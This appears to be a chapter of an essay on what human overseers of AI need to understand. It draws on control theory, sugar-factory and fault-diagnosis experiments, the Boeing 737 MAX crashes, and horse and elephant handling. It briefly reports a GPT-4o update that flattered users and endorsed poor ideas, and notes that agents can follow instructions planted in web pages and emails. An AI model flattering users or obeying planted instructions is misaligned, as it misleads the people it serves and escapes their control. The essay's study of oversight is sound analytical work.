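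The results showing that control requires a more substantial model concern changing conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that keep making good decisions after someone alters the process that generates their data. They proved that, for almost all tasks of the kind they considered, one could reconstruct the causes and probabilities behind everything that affects the agent's success from the agent's optimal decisions alone, given a large enough set of such changes. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to adapt.

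A loan model that has learned to penalise applications made at three in the morning will predict well as long as people who apply at that hour default more often. If the bank then starts sending out loan offers at night, all sorts of people will apply at that hour, and the model will overestimate their risk unless it has also learned what makes people default. That is causal knowledge in Woodward's sense.

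The theorem assumes a very demanding set of changes and requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment in ways that matter to its success. It covers predicting whether a borrower will repay, but not setting an interest rate that itself makes repayment harder. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that, judging by the phrase "even under mediation" in its title, extends the result to the excluded case.

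Pursuing long-term goals also requires a model, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed for agents whose actions do change their environment. They consider goals made up of as many as $n$ stages. The agent's chance of achieving any such goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. By offering the agent either-or goals and seeing which option it pursues, an outsider can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error of the estimate is at most

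$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.1 for goals of 51 stages and 0.05 for goals of 201. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate on goals of 201 stages also has a bound of 0.1. So even a rather unreliable agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. But if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action, nobody can recover such a model from its choices, even if they are perfect. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose probabilities don't change.

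The difference between next-step and long-range control seems relevant to oversight. Someone who corrects one triage level at a time is closer to the next-step agent, while someone who must plan how a department will cope with a month of changes to the tool is closer to the long-range one. This is only an analogy, because the theorems cover agents that can handle a very wide range of goals or changes, and few jobs require that of one person.

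### A thermostat and its owner

None of these theorems requires the model to be in the operator's head. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything. The commenter argued that the theorem doesn't describe thermostats, because the regulator in the theorem gets no information about the outcome. The writer replied that the setup was a toy model. Conant and Ashby did think their proof covered regulators that work by feedback, but the objection still makes an important point about how little a thermostat needs to regulate temperature.

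The gardener with the card responds to the weather, and so needs to know which weather calls for which action. A thermostat responds to the temperature itself, so it only needs to switch the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, whatever the cause. Feedback therefore replaces much of the knowledge that a regulator would otherwise need, but it can correct errors only after they occur. Ashby's example is a heated water bath whose thermostat cannot react to a cold flask until the water has begun to cool. He argued that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information the temperature carries about disturbances.

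Conant and Ashby compare this with a cow, whose brain also responds to falling blood temperature. When icy air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its nervous system detects the cold at the skin and reacts early. This reaction depends on a built-in connection between cold skin and future heat loss, which a simple thermostat doesn't have.

A hospital that adjusts its triage tool only after complaints relies on feedback in the same way. Ashby thought this was very useful in practice where harm varies in severity, because small errors then provide the information needed to prevent large ones. The approach is much less attractive where the first error could be a disaster, or where nobody would notice the small errors.

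A feedback controller may need a model of the disturbance it corrects without needing a model of the whole system. Under the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a disturbance if it is to remove the persistent error completely and keep doing so when the system's properties change slightly. The classic form of the principle applies to linear systems. For example, a heater whose output is proportional to the error will settle slightly below its target in a steady draught, because without any error it would produce no heat. Engineers solve this by adding a running total of past errors, which keeps increasing the heat until the error is gone. The total then stays constant, as the draught does, and in that sense it is a model of the draught. To cancel a daily cycle of warm and cold completely,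 the controller would need a component that can oscillate once a day, which, like the running total, is not a model of the house.

The owner of a thermostat can control the temperature without knowing how the heating system works. An engineer decided that a low reading should turn the boiler on, and an installer put the sensor well away from the radiator. The owner only has to know that a higher setting makes the room warmer, and can even be wrong about how the system works. In interviews in the 1980s, the anthropologist Willett Kempton found that some Americans treated the thermostat like a tap, turning it up further to make the heat come faster. Their *mental model*, the internal picture a person uses to predict and steer a system, was wrong for most heating systems, but they could still heat their homes.

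If a boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat without effect. The owner notices the cold and calls a heating engineer, who knows how boilers fail. Organisations can similarly divide knowledge between the device, written procedures and specialists on call. A house can go without heat for a few days, but a hospital that relies on a developer's engineers to explain strange triage recommendations needs to be able to work without the tool until they answer.

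### Running a sugar factory

In 1984, the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent reported experiments on what people need to know to control a system themselves. Participants managed an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. On each turn they chose one of 12 workforce sizes, from 100 to 1,200 workers, and saw the factory's output, which ranged from 1,000 to 12,000 tonnes. Output started at 6,000 tonnes, and participants had 30 turns to bring it to 9,000 and keep it there.

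Nobody told the participants the formula. The new output, in thousands of tonnes, was twice the workforce in hundreds minus the previous output, plus a random −1, 0 or 1. Because of the random part, Berry and Broadbent counted any output within 1,000 tonnes of the target as a success. A good manager has to adjust the workforce in response to the last output. Leaving the random part aside, choosing 800 workers after an output of 7,000 tonnes gives 9,000. The obvious approach of finding the right workforce and sticking to it fails badly. For example, keeping 900 workers after an output of 6,000 tonnes makes output alternate between 12,000 and 6,000.

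With practice, people got better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory responded. Instruction in how to reach and hold the target improved their answers but not their control. Control improved when people received the instruction and also had to talk through their decisions as they worked. Talking without the instruction made no difference. So the instruction could improve control, but people had to connect it to what they were doing.

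The participants may still have had some knowledge of the factory. In 1995, Zoltán Dienes and Richard Fahey found that people did well at the sugar task mainly in situations they had already handled correctly, which suggests that they were remembering particular cases. They would then be like the gardener with the card, except that they learned what to do by trial and error. In the same year, Axel Buchner, Joachim Funke and Berry pointed out that successful managers stay near the target and so see little of how the factory behaves away from it. They may therefore do worse on general questions about the factory because they run it well. This could be a serious weakness in an overseer, because someone whose system runs smoothly gets little experience of the conditions in which it goes wrong.

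### Learning an unfamiliar control panel

Another experiment from 1984 seems to support the opposite conclusion. David Kieras and Susan Bovair taught people to operate a simple panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights. Everyone learned the same procedures, including some for when a component failed. One group learned them by rote. The other group first studied a description of the device as the control system for a weapon on the starship Enterprise, which explained how power flowed from the ship through several components to the weapon.

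The group with the description learned the procedures in about a quarter less time, remembered them more accurately and carried them out faster. When a procedure contained unnecessary steps, this group was also far more likely to find the shortcut. A second experiment suggested that the description helped because people could use it to work out the procedures for themselves instead of memorising every step.

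Kieras and Bovair then tested which parts of the description mattered. It helped people to know which control was connected to which component and how power flowed between them, but the science-fiction story and general principles about the components didn't help. If a light shows that one component has failed, someone who knows these connections can infer which switch sends power by another route. They concluded that a description of a device is useful only if it lets people infer exactly what to do. It adds little if the procedures are easy to learn by rote, or if the user will never have to work one out.

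### Diagnosing faults

Theory seems most likely to help with fault-finding. In a 1977 study by Andrew Shepherd and colleagues, trainees learned to diagnose failures in a chemical plant from the instruments on a simulated control panel. One group received no explanation of the plant, a second learned the theory of how it worked, and a third learned diagnostic rules. For example, if the level in a vessel is high but little is flowing through its outlet line, the likely cause is a failed pump or a valve stuck shut.

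After practice, the groups were about equally good at recognising faults they had seen before. On new faults, the trainees who had learned rules did best, and those who had learned only the theory did no better than those given no explanation.

This appears to conflict directly with Kieras and Bovair, whose participants benefited from learning how the device worked, but the theory of the plant was probably like the general principles that made no difference to those participants. A trainee may know how a distillation column separates liquids and still not know what a stuck valve looks like on the panel. The rules connected faults to what trainees saw on the panel. Writing them also required knowledge of the plant, because only someone who knew how vessels, pumps and valves were connected could have written the one about the outlet line. Whoever wrote the rules had already done the reasoning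 that trainees in the theory group had to attempt under pressure.

The sugar factory also fits this explanation. Its managers saw the result of every decision immediately, and the same situations recurred, so remembering what had worked was enough. Such practice is probably the best preparation for routine control, although the skill can fade if automation takes over the routine work. An operator who has to work out a new procedure needs to know how the controls connect to the parts. Finding an unfamiliar fault requires knowing how different failures appear from the operator's position, which good rules can teach.

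These findings should be applied to AI with care, because the participants worked with small simulations for short periods and the experimenters knew exactly how each simulated system worked. Nobody can give the overseer of a large learned model an equally complete diagram of how it works inside. But the useful part of Kieras and Bovair's description was fairly modest, and hospitals could provide something similar for the equipment around the model. Triage staff could learn which monitor supplies the blood-oxygen reading, what the tool does when the reading is missing, and which setting sends doubtful cases to a doctor. If a sensor failed and a whole row of patients was suddenly marked urgent, a nurse who knew this could work out why without knowing anything about the model's weights.

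Rules for finding faults are harder to transfer to learned models. The new faults in the chemical plant study were unfamiliar to the trainees, but the study's designers knew them. When a learned model fails in a way its developers have never seen, there may be no rule that covers the failure and no experienced colleague who recognises it. The overseer can then only notice that the results look wrong, or that the case is unlike anything the rules were written for, and take the decision away from the system.

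## The comparison with driving a car

A driver can hear her engine knocking and not know what has gone wrong, but still know enough to pull over and call someone who can tell her. For this reason, people who doubt that AI demands special understanding often compare it to a car. Mark Watts, who writes about AI in medicine, is content not to know how an internal combustion engine works, and he expects opaque AI to be accepted as it proves useful.

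A careful defender of the comparison would argue that other measures prevent more harm than teaching people how a machine works, not that ignorance is harmless. Hundreds of millions of people drive at speeds that could kill them. A compulsory course on combustion would take up a great deal of their time and probably prevent very few crashes, because hardly anyone crashes through misunderstanding combustion. Practice at the wheel, better roads and better cars do far more good. By the same reasoning, a hospital that sends its nurses to lectures on neural networks is wasting hours they could have spent practising with the triage tool.

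### What a driver knows

A driver who knows nothing about pistons still has to know a lot. Her behavioural understanding includes knowing that the car takes longer to stop on a wet road, and that braking on an icy bend may send it straight on. Her task understanding includes knowing who gives way at a roundabout and what a safe gap looks like. She recognises signs of trouble, such as a red light on the dashboard, a smell of burning or a steady pull to one side. She also knows when to stop driving, for example in thick fog or when she has caught herself nodding off, so her boundary awareness covers both the car and herself.

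A nurse who knew a triage tool as well as a driver knows a car would know which patients' urgency it tends to underestimate, what it does when a blood-pressure reading is missing, and which patients to assess without it. If the comparison holds, the nurse doesn't need to learn how the tool works internally but does need to learn nearly everything else about it. A hospital might struggle to teach this because someone has to find it out first.

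### Why a driver can stop there

Early motorists needed to know more about their cars than later drivers did. According to an essay from the University of Houston, owners of the Ford Model T could look straight down into the transmission and had to know how to fix it when it broke. They also had to learn Ford's arrangement of controls, in which the right-hand pedal was the brake and a lever by the steering wheel worked the throttle. Later drivers could manage without such knowledge because manufacturers, mechanics and governments had it and did the work that required it, and because drivers rarely needed it themselves.

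The comparison with AI is only as good as the match on these conditions.

| Condition | Cars | Current AI models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard controls | Wheel and pedals work alike in almost every car | Partly: everyone can type a request, but small changes of wording can change the result |
| Same response every time | The wheel has the same effect tomorrow as today | Often not |
| Failures that show | Most faults cause a noise, a smell or a warning light | Often not |
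| Engineers who understand the design | Yes | Only in part |
| Approval before sale | Yes, though US manufacturers certify their own cars | For some uses |
| Licensed users | Yes | Rarely, and the licence seldom covers the AI |
| Regular inspection | In many countries | No general scheme, though some developers allow third-party audits |
| Recall | Yes | Quick for models that the developer hosts, impossible for copies people have downloaded |
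| Liability | Settled law, usually with compulsory insurance | Unsettled |

The first three rows concern the machine itself, and AI does badly on them. A chatbot's software usually picks words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The developer can also change the model overnight, whereas a driver would be alarmed if a car's steering changed that way. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is very fast compared with car recalls.

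AI agents have another problem with controls. An agent reads web pages and emails as it works, and it can follow instructions that a stranger has planted in them. The equivalent fault in a car would let roadside signs steer it.

Many AI failures are also silent. A chatbot's false statements are as fluent as its true ones, and an agent's code can add up invoices wrongly without producing an error message. Cars have silent faults too, such as worn brake pads, and regular inspection exists largely to find them.

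Automotive engineers know what each part of a car engine is for and what would happen if a valve stuck, even though nobody can say exactly what is happening inside a particular engine at 70 miles an hour. The developers of a large AI model don't know this much about its weights. Someone trying to predict the model's failures would need to know the rules it has learned. A contributor to Communications of the ACM maintains that we know exactly how deep learning works, but this is true only of the training procedure.

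A buyer also learns less from the approval of an AI model than from the approval of a car. Other people have already tested the functions in an established software library, but nobody has tested a function that a model has just written on request. In *AI's black box problem*, the blogger kevclark makes the related point that conventional programs rest on layers of other programs, down to the hardware, whereas someone who asks an AI for a program need not even know what language it is in. The AI Act provides for high-risk systems, such as triage tools, to be assessed before sale. This is the closest equivalent to approving a type of car, but most everyday uses fall outside the high-risk category.

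Legislatures at least know how to create licensing and liability rules. A nurse already has a licence, though the exam tested her nursing and not her use of a triage tool. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product, which should make it easier for people to claim compensation from the maker of a defective AI system.

On balance, AI today is closer to driving in the Model T's time than to driving now. In one respect it is worse, because a Model T's owner could look inside and see what was wrong.

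### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation meets nearly all the conditions in the table, often more strictly than driving does. Airline pilots train for years, and regulators examine each type of aircraft before it carries passengers. Yet two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, in large part because pilots and regulators did not know enough about one piece of software.

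The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the angle appeared too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A pilot could stop it by pressing a trim switch on the control column, which tilts the stabiliser back. About five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS would push the nose down again if the angle still appeared too steep.

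Pilots did not know this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of what the system did and could not judge what pilots needed to learn about it.

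The rest of the FAA was not much better informed. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing trim system, with a limited range and use, so it was "not an area of emphasis" for the regulator, according to The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*. During test flights in 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to push the nose down in some conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), which covers the same government inspector general's inquiry, reports that Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that the safety assessments did not consistently keep up with the design, and that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals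 to Boeing. Several FAA engineers told the inspector general that they first saw a full picture of how MCAS worked in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash (The Columbian, *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*).

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concludes that even Boeing's chief project engineer did not fully understand MCAS when approving it.

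### How the two accidents unfolded

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who was travelling in the spare seat on the flight deck, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut the electric power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely. The captain wrote up some of the warnings in the maintenance log but, according to the House committee's report, didn't mention the switches.

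The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta as flight 610, with 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the flight almost second by second. The two sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees before the aircraft left the ground. At take-off the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and messages warned that the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds, and then different heights. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer took more than a minute to find it.

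While the first officer read, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about five and a half minutes, and each time the captain used the trim switch to bring it back up. He then asked the first officer to take over but, as far as KNKT's account shows, didn't explain what he had been doing with the switch. The first officer trimmed the nose up for only three seconds. MCAS then pushed it down for eight, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

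The crew also had no way of knowing that MCAS worked only when the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings at low speed, were fully in. The flight recorder data show that the long series of pushes began in the same second that the flaps finished retracting, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of the flaps beforehand. A crew who knew this might have left the flaps out or extended them again.

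The second crash was Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019. A sensor failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa, MCAS pushed the nose down four times, and all 157 people on board died within about six minutes. This crew had more guidance than the first, because in November 2018 the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. Ethiopia's preliminary report, from April 2019, records that the crew cut the power to the motor but then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. Electric trim was working again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

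Investigators still disagree about this flight. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises Ethiopia's official conclusion that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that operators already had information about MCAS and that the Ethiopian inquiry had neglected human performance. The accident is therefore weaker evidence than the Lion Air crash about the effect of keeping pilots uninformed.

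### What the pilots lacked

The Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200. A degree in aeronautical engineering would have helped them little, because nobody can work out from aerodynamics that a manufacturer has installed a particular function and connected it to one sensor. They lacked behavioural knowledge that would fit in a short paragraph: with the flaps in, a false reading from one sensor can make the nose drop repeatedly, and two switches on the flight deck will stop it.

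The pilot in the spare seat had no such paragraph either, and he still found the switches. Boeing had relied on pilots to do that. According to AirlineRatings' summary of KNKT's findings, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, and it didn't test repeated false activations in a simulator. But the third pilot's hands were free, and he wasn't responsible for the radio or the checklist. To the captain, the fault also didn't look much like a runaway stabiliser, because it stopped whenever he pressed the trim switch. One observer's success on one flight shows that a crew could work out the answer, but not that crews would do so reliably with alarms sounding and only minutes to spare.

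The regulator, by contrast, did not know that MCAS had been made stronger. Its certification engineers could presumably have understood an explanation of the system easily, but they were judging an earlier version. Hospitals face the same danger when a supplier updates a triage tool. The nurse's habits, the hospital's training and the original approval are all based on the old version, and they become misleading if nobody reports what has changed.

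### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the comparison can accept all this and still think it proves little about ordinary AI use. Airliners are among the most dangerous machines people operate, whereas most people ask AI for help with emails, recipes or summaries, and they can delete a bad draft. Driving is riskier than that, so requiring AI to meet every condition in the table before people use it freely would be stricter than the comparison warrants. Model T owners also put up with breakdowns while the institutions developed, rather than waiting for inspections and recalls.

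The point about low stakes seems right for instrumental use, where the user can see the result and discard it. It is less convincing for agents, which can delete files or send payments before anyone looks, and for decisions about other people. If a tool wrongly ranks a patient as a low priority, the patient can't undo the wait. Small harms can also add up, as they would if the tool rated thousands of older women slightly too low.

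The missing institutions can probably be built, though the MAX suggests that having them isn't enough. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the regulations, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that, as systems become more complex, complying with every rule does not necessarily ensure safety. Other conditions in the table depend on the technology. Legislators can require a licence or an audit, but they can't make a learned model fail visibly. A long record of reliable results, like those regulators demand for medicines, might partly make up for this.

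After the crashes, regulators around the world grounded the MAX, for 20 months according to Flightradar24, while Boeing changed the software. Boeing says MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Engineers could find and replace the faulty rule because people had written the rules that MCAS followed. Watts himself mentions a medical algorithm that people fixed after working out what each of its inputs did. The developer of a large AI model can seldom make such a repair. It can retrain the model and test it again, but even if the failure doesn't recur in the tests, the developer may not know whether the rule behind it is gone.

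## The comparison with handling large animals

A developer who retrains a large AI model after a failure is in much the same position as the trainer of a horse that panics at plastic bags. The trainer can only show the horse bags until it stops reacting, and can't look inside it to check that the fear has gone. In this respect, AI models are more like animals than cars.

A horse has aims of its own, such as staying with the herd, and weighs several times as much as its rider, and an elephant is stronger still. People have managed both for thousands of years, mostly without knowing how brains work. Even now, nobody understands a horse's brain as well as engineers understand a car engine. If the comparison holds, people can control something whose workings nobody understands well. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CBS News that we know no more about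 what goes on inside a really complicated AI system than inside a person's brain.

*War Elephants* (2024), a paper on military AI, describes horses as self-driving vehicles, pigeons as communications networks and elephants as lethal autonomous weapons. It recommends training specialist "AI Operators", who would know how AI systems behave, just as handlers know how their animals behave.

### How people manage horses

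Breeders do part of the work of making a horse manageable before anyone rides it. The best evidence that breeding can change temperament comes from an experiment with silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He and his colleagues bred only the tamest foxes, which they chose by watching how the animals reacted to people. By the tenth generation, about 18% of the cubs whimpered for human attention and licked people as dogs do. The researchers didn't need to know which genes were responsible. Horse breeders have presumably done something similar, less systematically, for much longer.

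*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, a NASA report by Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003), describes the usual method of training a horse. The trainer applies pressure, for instance with the leg, and releases it when the horse responds, so the relief acts as a reward. Each new task should be no more than one step away from something the horse already knows. Trainers also gradually expose a young horse to sacks and other odd objects until it ignores them. Signals should be consistent, because a horse that gets confusing ones becomes tense and may start to ignore its rider.

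An animal can learn something other than what its trainer meant to teach. Scientific American's *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, by a former animal trainer, gives the example of a dog whose owner always says "sit" just as the oven buzzer goes off. The dog comes to treat the buzzer as a command. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners had been moving their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop at that sign. Pfungst worked this out by changing the conditions of the test, without any knowledge of the horse's brain. A bank could test its loan model in the same way and discover that it was responding to the time of day.

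Riders also read signs of what a horse is about to do. According to Flemisch and colleagues, ears laid flat back mean anger, and ears pointing forward mean interest if the body is relaxed and fear if it is tense. A rider who concludes that the horse is afraid of a sack and wants to go home is taking what Dennett called the intentional stance, which usually works with horses. Good riders know the horse's limits. For example, a running horse can't see an obstacle directly in front of its feet and relies on what it saw several strides earlier.

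All this is behavioural understanding and boundary awareness, and how much a person needs depends on the job. Flemisch and colleagues note that many people who drive carts for practical purposes learn through informal instruction and trial and error, but riding well takes substantial training. Even a trained rider has to stay alert on a routine ride.

### Loose rein and tight rein

Flemisch and colleagues were interested in horses because of a problem with aircraft automation. Airline pilots in the late twentieth century spent much of their time supervising automation through displays, and often asked what it was doing now. When something went wrong, they were badly placed to notice or step in.

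The report gives the example of someone cycling through a crowded park, late for an appointment and unsure of the way. The cyclist can't steer and read a map at once, so they have to keep stopping. A policeman on horseback can look at other things as he rides, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and he can feel what it is doing through the saddle and reins.

The rider can also vary how much he leaves to the horse. On a *loose rein*, the horse picks its own path while the rider attends to something else. On a *tight rein*, the rider directs it closely, as in dressage. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that these may be two ends of a continuum, and they propose designing vehicles to work in a similar way, an idea they call the *H-metaphor*. The driver would hold something like a joystick that pushes back, so they would always feel what the vehicle was doing, and they could take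 back control by gripping it more firmly. If the vehicle's sensors detected danger or found no clear path, it would behave more cautiously and alert the driver. If the driver passed out, it would move to a safe state.

MCAS was close to the opposite of this, since the Lion Air captain could feel the nose drop but couldn't tell what was causing it.

The H-metaphor is a design idea, and the 2003 report doesn't test whether it makes anyone safer. Flemisch and colleagues call it premature to think that engineers could build anything as capable as a horse, and they say they don't want a temperamental vehicle. But their approach to the problem of understanding is good. They would have designers make the automation's state and intentions easy to perceive instead of teaching drivers how it works.

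Operators can already vary how much freedom they give an AI agent, as a rider does with a horse. A hospital might let an agent sort old files with little supervision but require approval for every change to a patient's record. Knowing when to tighten control is harder. A rider feels the horse tense up even while looking at a map, whereas someone supervising an agent may see only a written summary after the work is finished.

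### Why zoos put up barriers

Elephants are a harder case than horses because people have mostly caught and trained them instead of breeding them for temperament over many generations. In the traditional method, called *free contact*, a keeper walks among the elephants and controls them by becoming the dominant member of their group. The keeper uses food, praise and a stick with a metal hook. *The Changing Face of Elephant Management in the United States* (Priest, 1994) describes this method at San Diego's two zoological parks, where control depended on the keeper's relationship with each elephant and keepers passed on their techniques largely by word of mouth.

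Handling elephants was dangerous. Priest reports, from a colleague's count, that elephants had killed 17 keepers in the United States since 1976, eight of them in the previous five years. For scale, zoos in the main US zoo association held 307 elephants in 1994, though some of the deaths may have happened outside those zoos. Knowing an animal for a long time did not always keep keepers safe. A 2008 literature review by the American Veterinary Medical Association explains that male elephants periodically enter musth, a state in which they can become excitable and hard to control.

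In 1989 the San Diego Wild Animal Park tried a different method, *protected contact*, in which the keeper stays behind a barrier. The keeper blows a whistle when the elephant does the right thing and then gives it food. Elephants learn to touch a foam target, and the keeper moves the target to get an elephant to present a foot for trimming or an ear for a blood sample. Keepers don't punish the elephant, and it can walk away. The first trial lasted 45 days and involved two bulls that nobody had handled in free contact for several years. Both responded well. In January 1991, before the next trial began, a female elephant at the park stepped on a keeper and killed her. The next trial lasted six months and deliberately included animals that the managers considered their worst cases. By October 1992 the park was managing a large group of elephants this way. Keepers got blood samples from one bull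 on nearly every attempt, and only slightly less often when he was in musth.

The barrier makes misjudging an elephant less dangerous. A keeper who misreads one in free contact may die, but behind a barrier the same mistake may only mean going without a blood sample. Keepers still need to understand elephants when they work behind a barrier. San Diego's keepers had to pass written exams on training methods and elephant behaviour, and according to the veterinary review, a trainer must still understand the elephant's mood, its reach and the limits of the barrier.

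The US Association of Zoos and Aquariums' standards (AZA, 2012) required member zoos to use barriers or restraints with elephants from September 2014, with no exemptions after June 2017. Keepers could share unrestricted space with elephants only in well-defined circumstances. "There were simply too many accidents," a spokesman said, according to International Business Times.

Most evidence on how much protected contact helps comes from groups that campaigned for it. In Animal People's *American Zoo Association to require "protected contact" elephant care*, the animal rights organisation PETA counts 15 deaths and more than 135 injuries, with no deaths and only one injury at zoos that used protected contact. *Dramatic Policy Shift That Ends Some Cruel Training of Elephants in Zoos*, from another campaign group, reports 31 keepers injured or killed since 1990, and also no deaths under protected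 contact. The totals don't match, and neither group says how many hours keepers worked under each system. The veterinary review found no good data comparing the safety of the two systems. It is still easy to believe that protected contact reduces harm, because the barrier makes it harder for an elephant to reach a keeper. Zoos also tended to put their most dangerous elephants behind barriers, which should have made protected contact look less safe than it was.

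### Who pays for the damage

The law on dangerous animals doesn't depend on whether anyone understands them. In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* imposes *strict liability* on keepers in some cases, so they must pay for damage their animals cause even if they were careful.

A species counts as dangerous if it isn't commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are normally likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. Anyone who keeps a tiger is therefore liable for the damage it does, however gentle it has always been, unless an exception applies, such as when the victim was entirely at fault or voluntarily accepted the risk.

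For other animals, such as dogs and horses, the keeper is liable if three conditions hold. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe. The likelihood must come from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that normally appears only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper must also have known about that characteristic. Judges have complained about this rule for years. Deka Chambers' *Briefing PI July 2021* (2021) records that one called it "oracular and opaque" and another called its drafting "grotesque".

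The leading case, *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), shows how little a keeper has to know to be liable. Something frightened several horses in a field one night, and they broke out and collided with a car on a main road. Nobody established what had scared them, and the trial court didn't find the owners negligent over the fencing. The House of Lords still held the owners liable, by a majority, because horses are known to bolt in a panic and the owners knew this.

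Strict liability gives people who can't predict an animal a reason to restrain it, insure it or not keep it at all. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting the 1971 Act to cover users who release AI agents and lose control of them. It also raises the problem that an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, so its user wouldn't know it was dangerous.

Under the Act, that problem arises only for tame animals. If legislators placed AI agents in the dangerous class, users would be liable for harm regardless of what they knew. But it is hard to say which agents belong there. A court can find out how adult tigers normally behave, but a model released last month has no comparable record. The Act also considers what the keeper or the keeper's staff knew, but not what the breeder knew. A hospital using an AI agent may not know about a dangerous tendency that the developer has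 already seen in tests, so a workable law would probably have to cover developers too. The Act keeps an escaped animal's last keeper responsible for it until someone else becomes its keeper, and that provision would transfer easily to AI.

### The ox and the tiger cub

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, is the best-known advocate of comparing robots with animals. According to Corbyn's summary in *AI ethicist Kate Darling*, her book *The New Breed* makes the case that treating robots and AI more like animals in our thinking would prepare people better for what is coming.

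Darling explains her reasons in an interview with Kozlov, *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*. She thinks the constant comparison of AI with human intelligence makes little sense because the two work so differently, and that it leads people to assume robots will replace them. Like robots, animals can sense, make decisions and learn, and people have long used them for skills that humans lack, as a farmer uses an ox. Nobody worries that a person who gets a dog will stop needing human company. The danger she sees in the technology is "humans exploiting humans", for example when a company uses a companion robot to manipulate the robot's owner.

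The comparison with animals is helpful for questions of responsibility, because nobody blames the ox when a farmer uses it to plough up a neighbour's field. It is less helpful for judging whether people can control a system. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) observes that comparisons between robots and animals usually involve pets and domesticated animals. Flemisch and colleagues point out that horses are among the few animals that people have managed to domesticate, and among the even fewer that they can ride. The long history of working animals therefore covers only the species that turned out to be manageable. It doesn't show that people can learn to handle any powerful animal they acquire, and those who keep tigers, for example, have generally relied on cages.

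*Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, is open to the same objection. It likens a certain kind of agent to a guide dog, with limited freedom and a particular person to serve, and calls this "a structural observation" rather than a metaphor. The comparison may hold for an agent that can do only a few things, but the overseer of a more capable agent needs to find out whether it will stay within a guide dog's role.

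In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) argue that the comparison misleads people about the moral status of humanoid robots and about legal liability. According to the University of Bergen's summary, they accept that both robots and animals can be trained and can help or harm people, but object that animals suffer and robots do not. This difference matters a great deal for moral status but seems less important for liability, since a tiger's keeper is liable because tigers are dangerous, whether or not they suffer. A better reason to treat robots and animals differently in law is that a company made the robot and could have made it differently.

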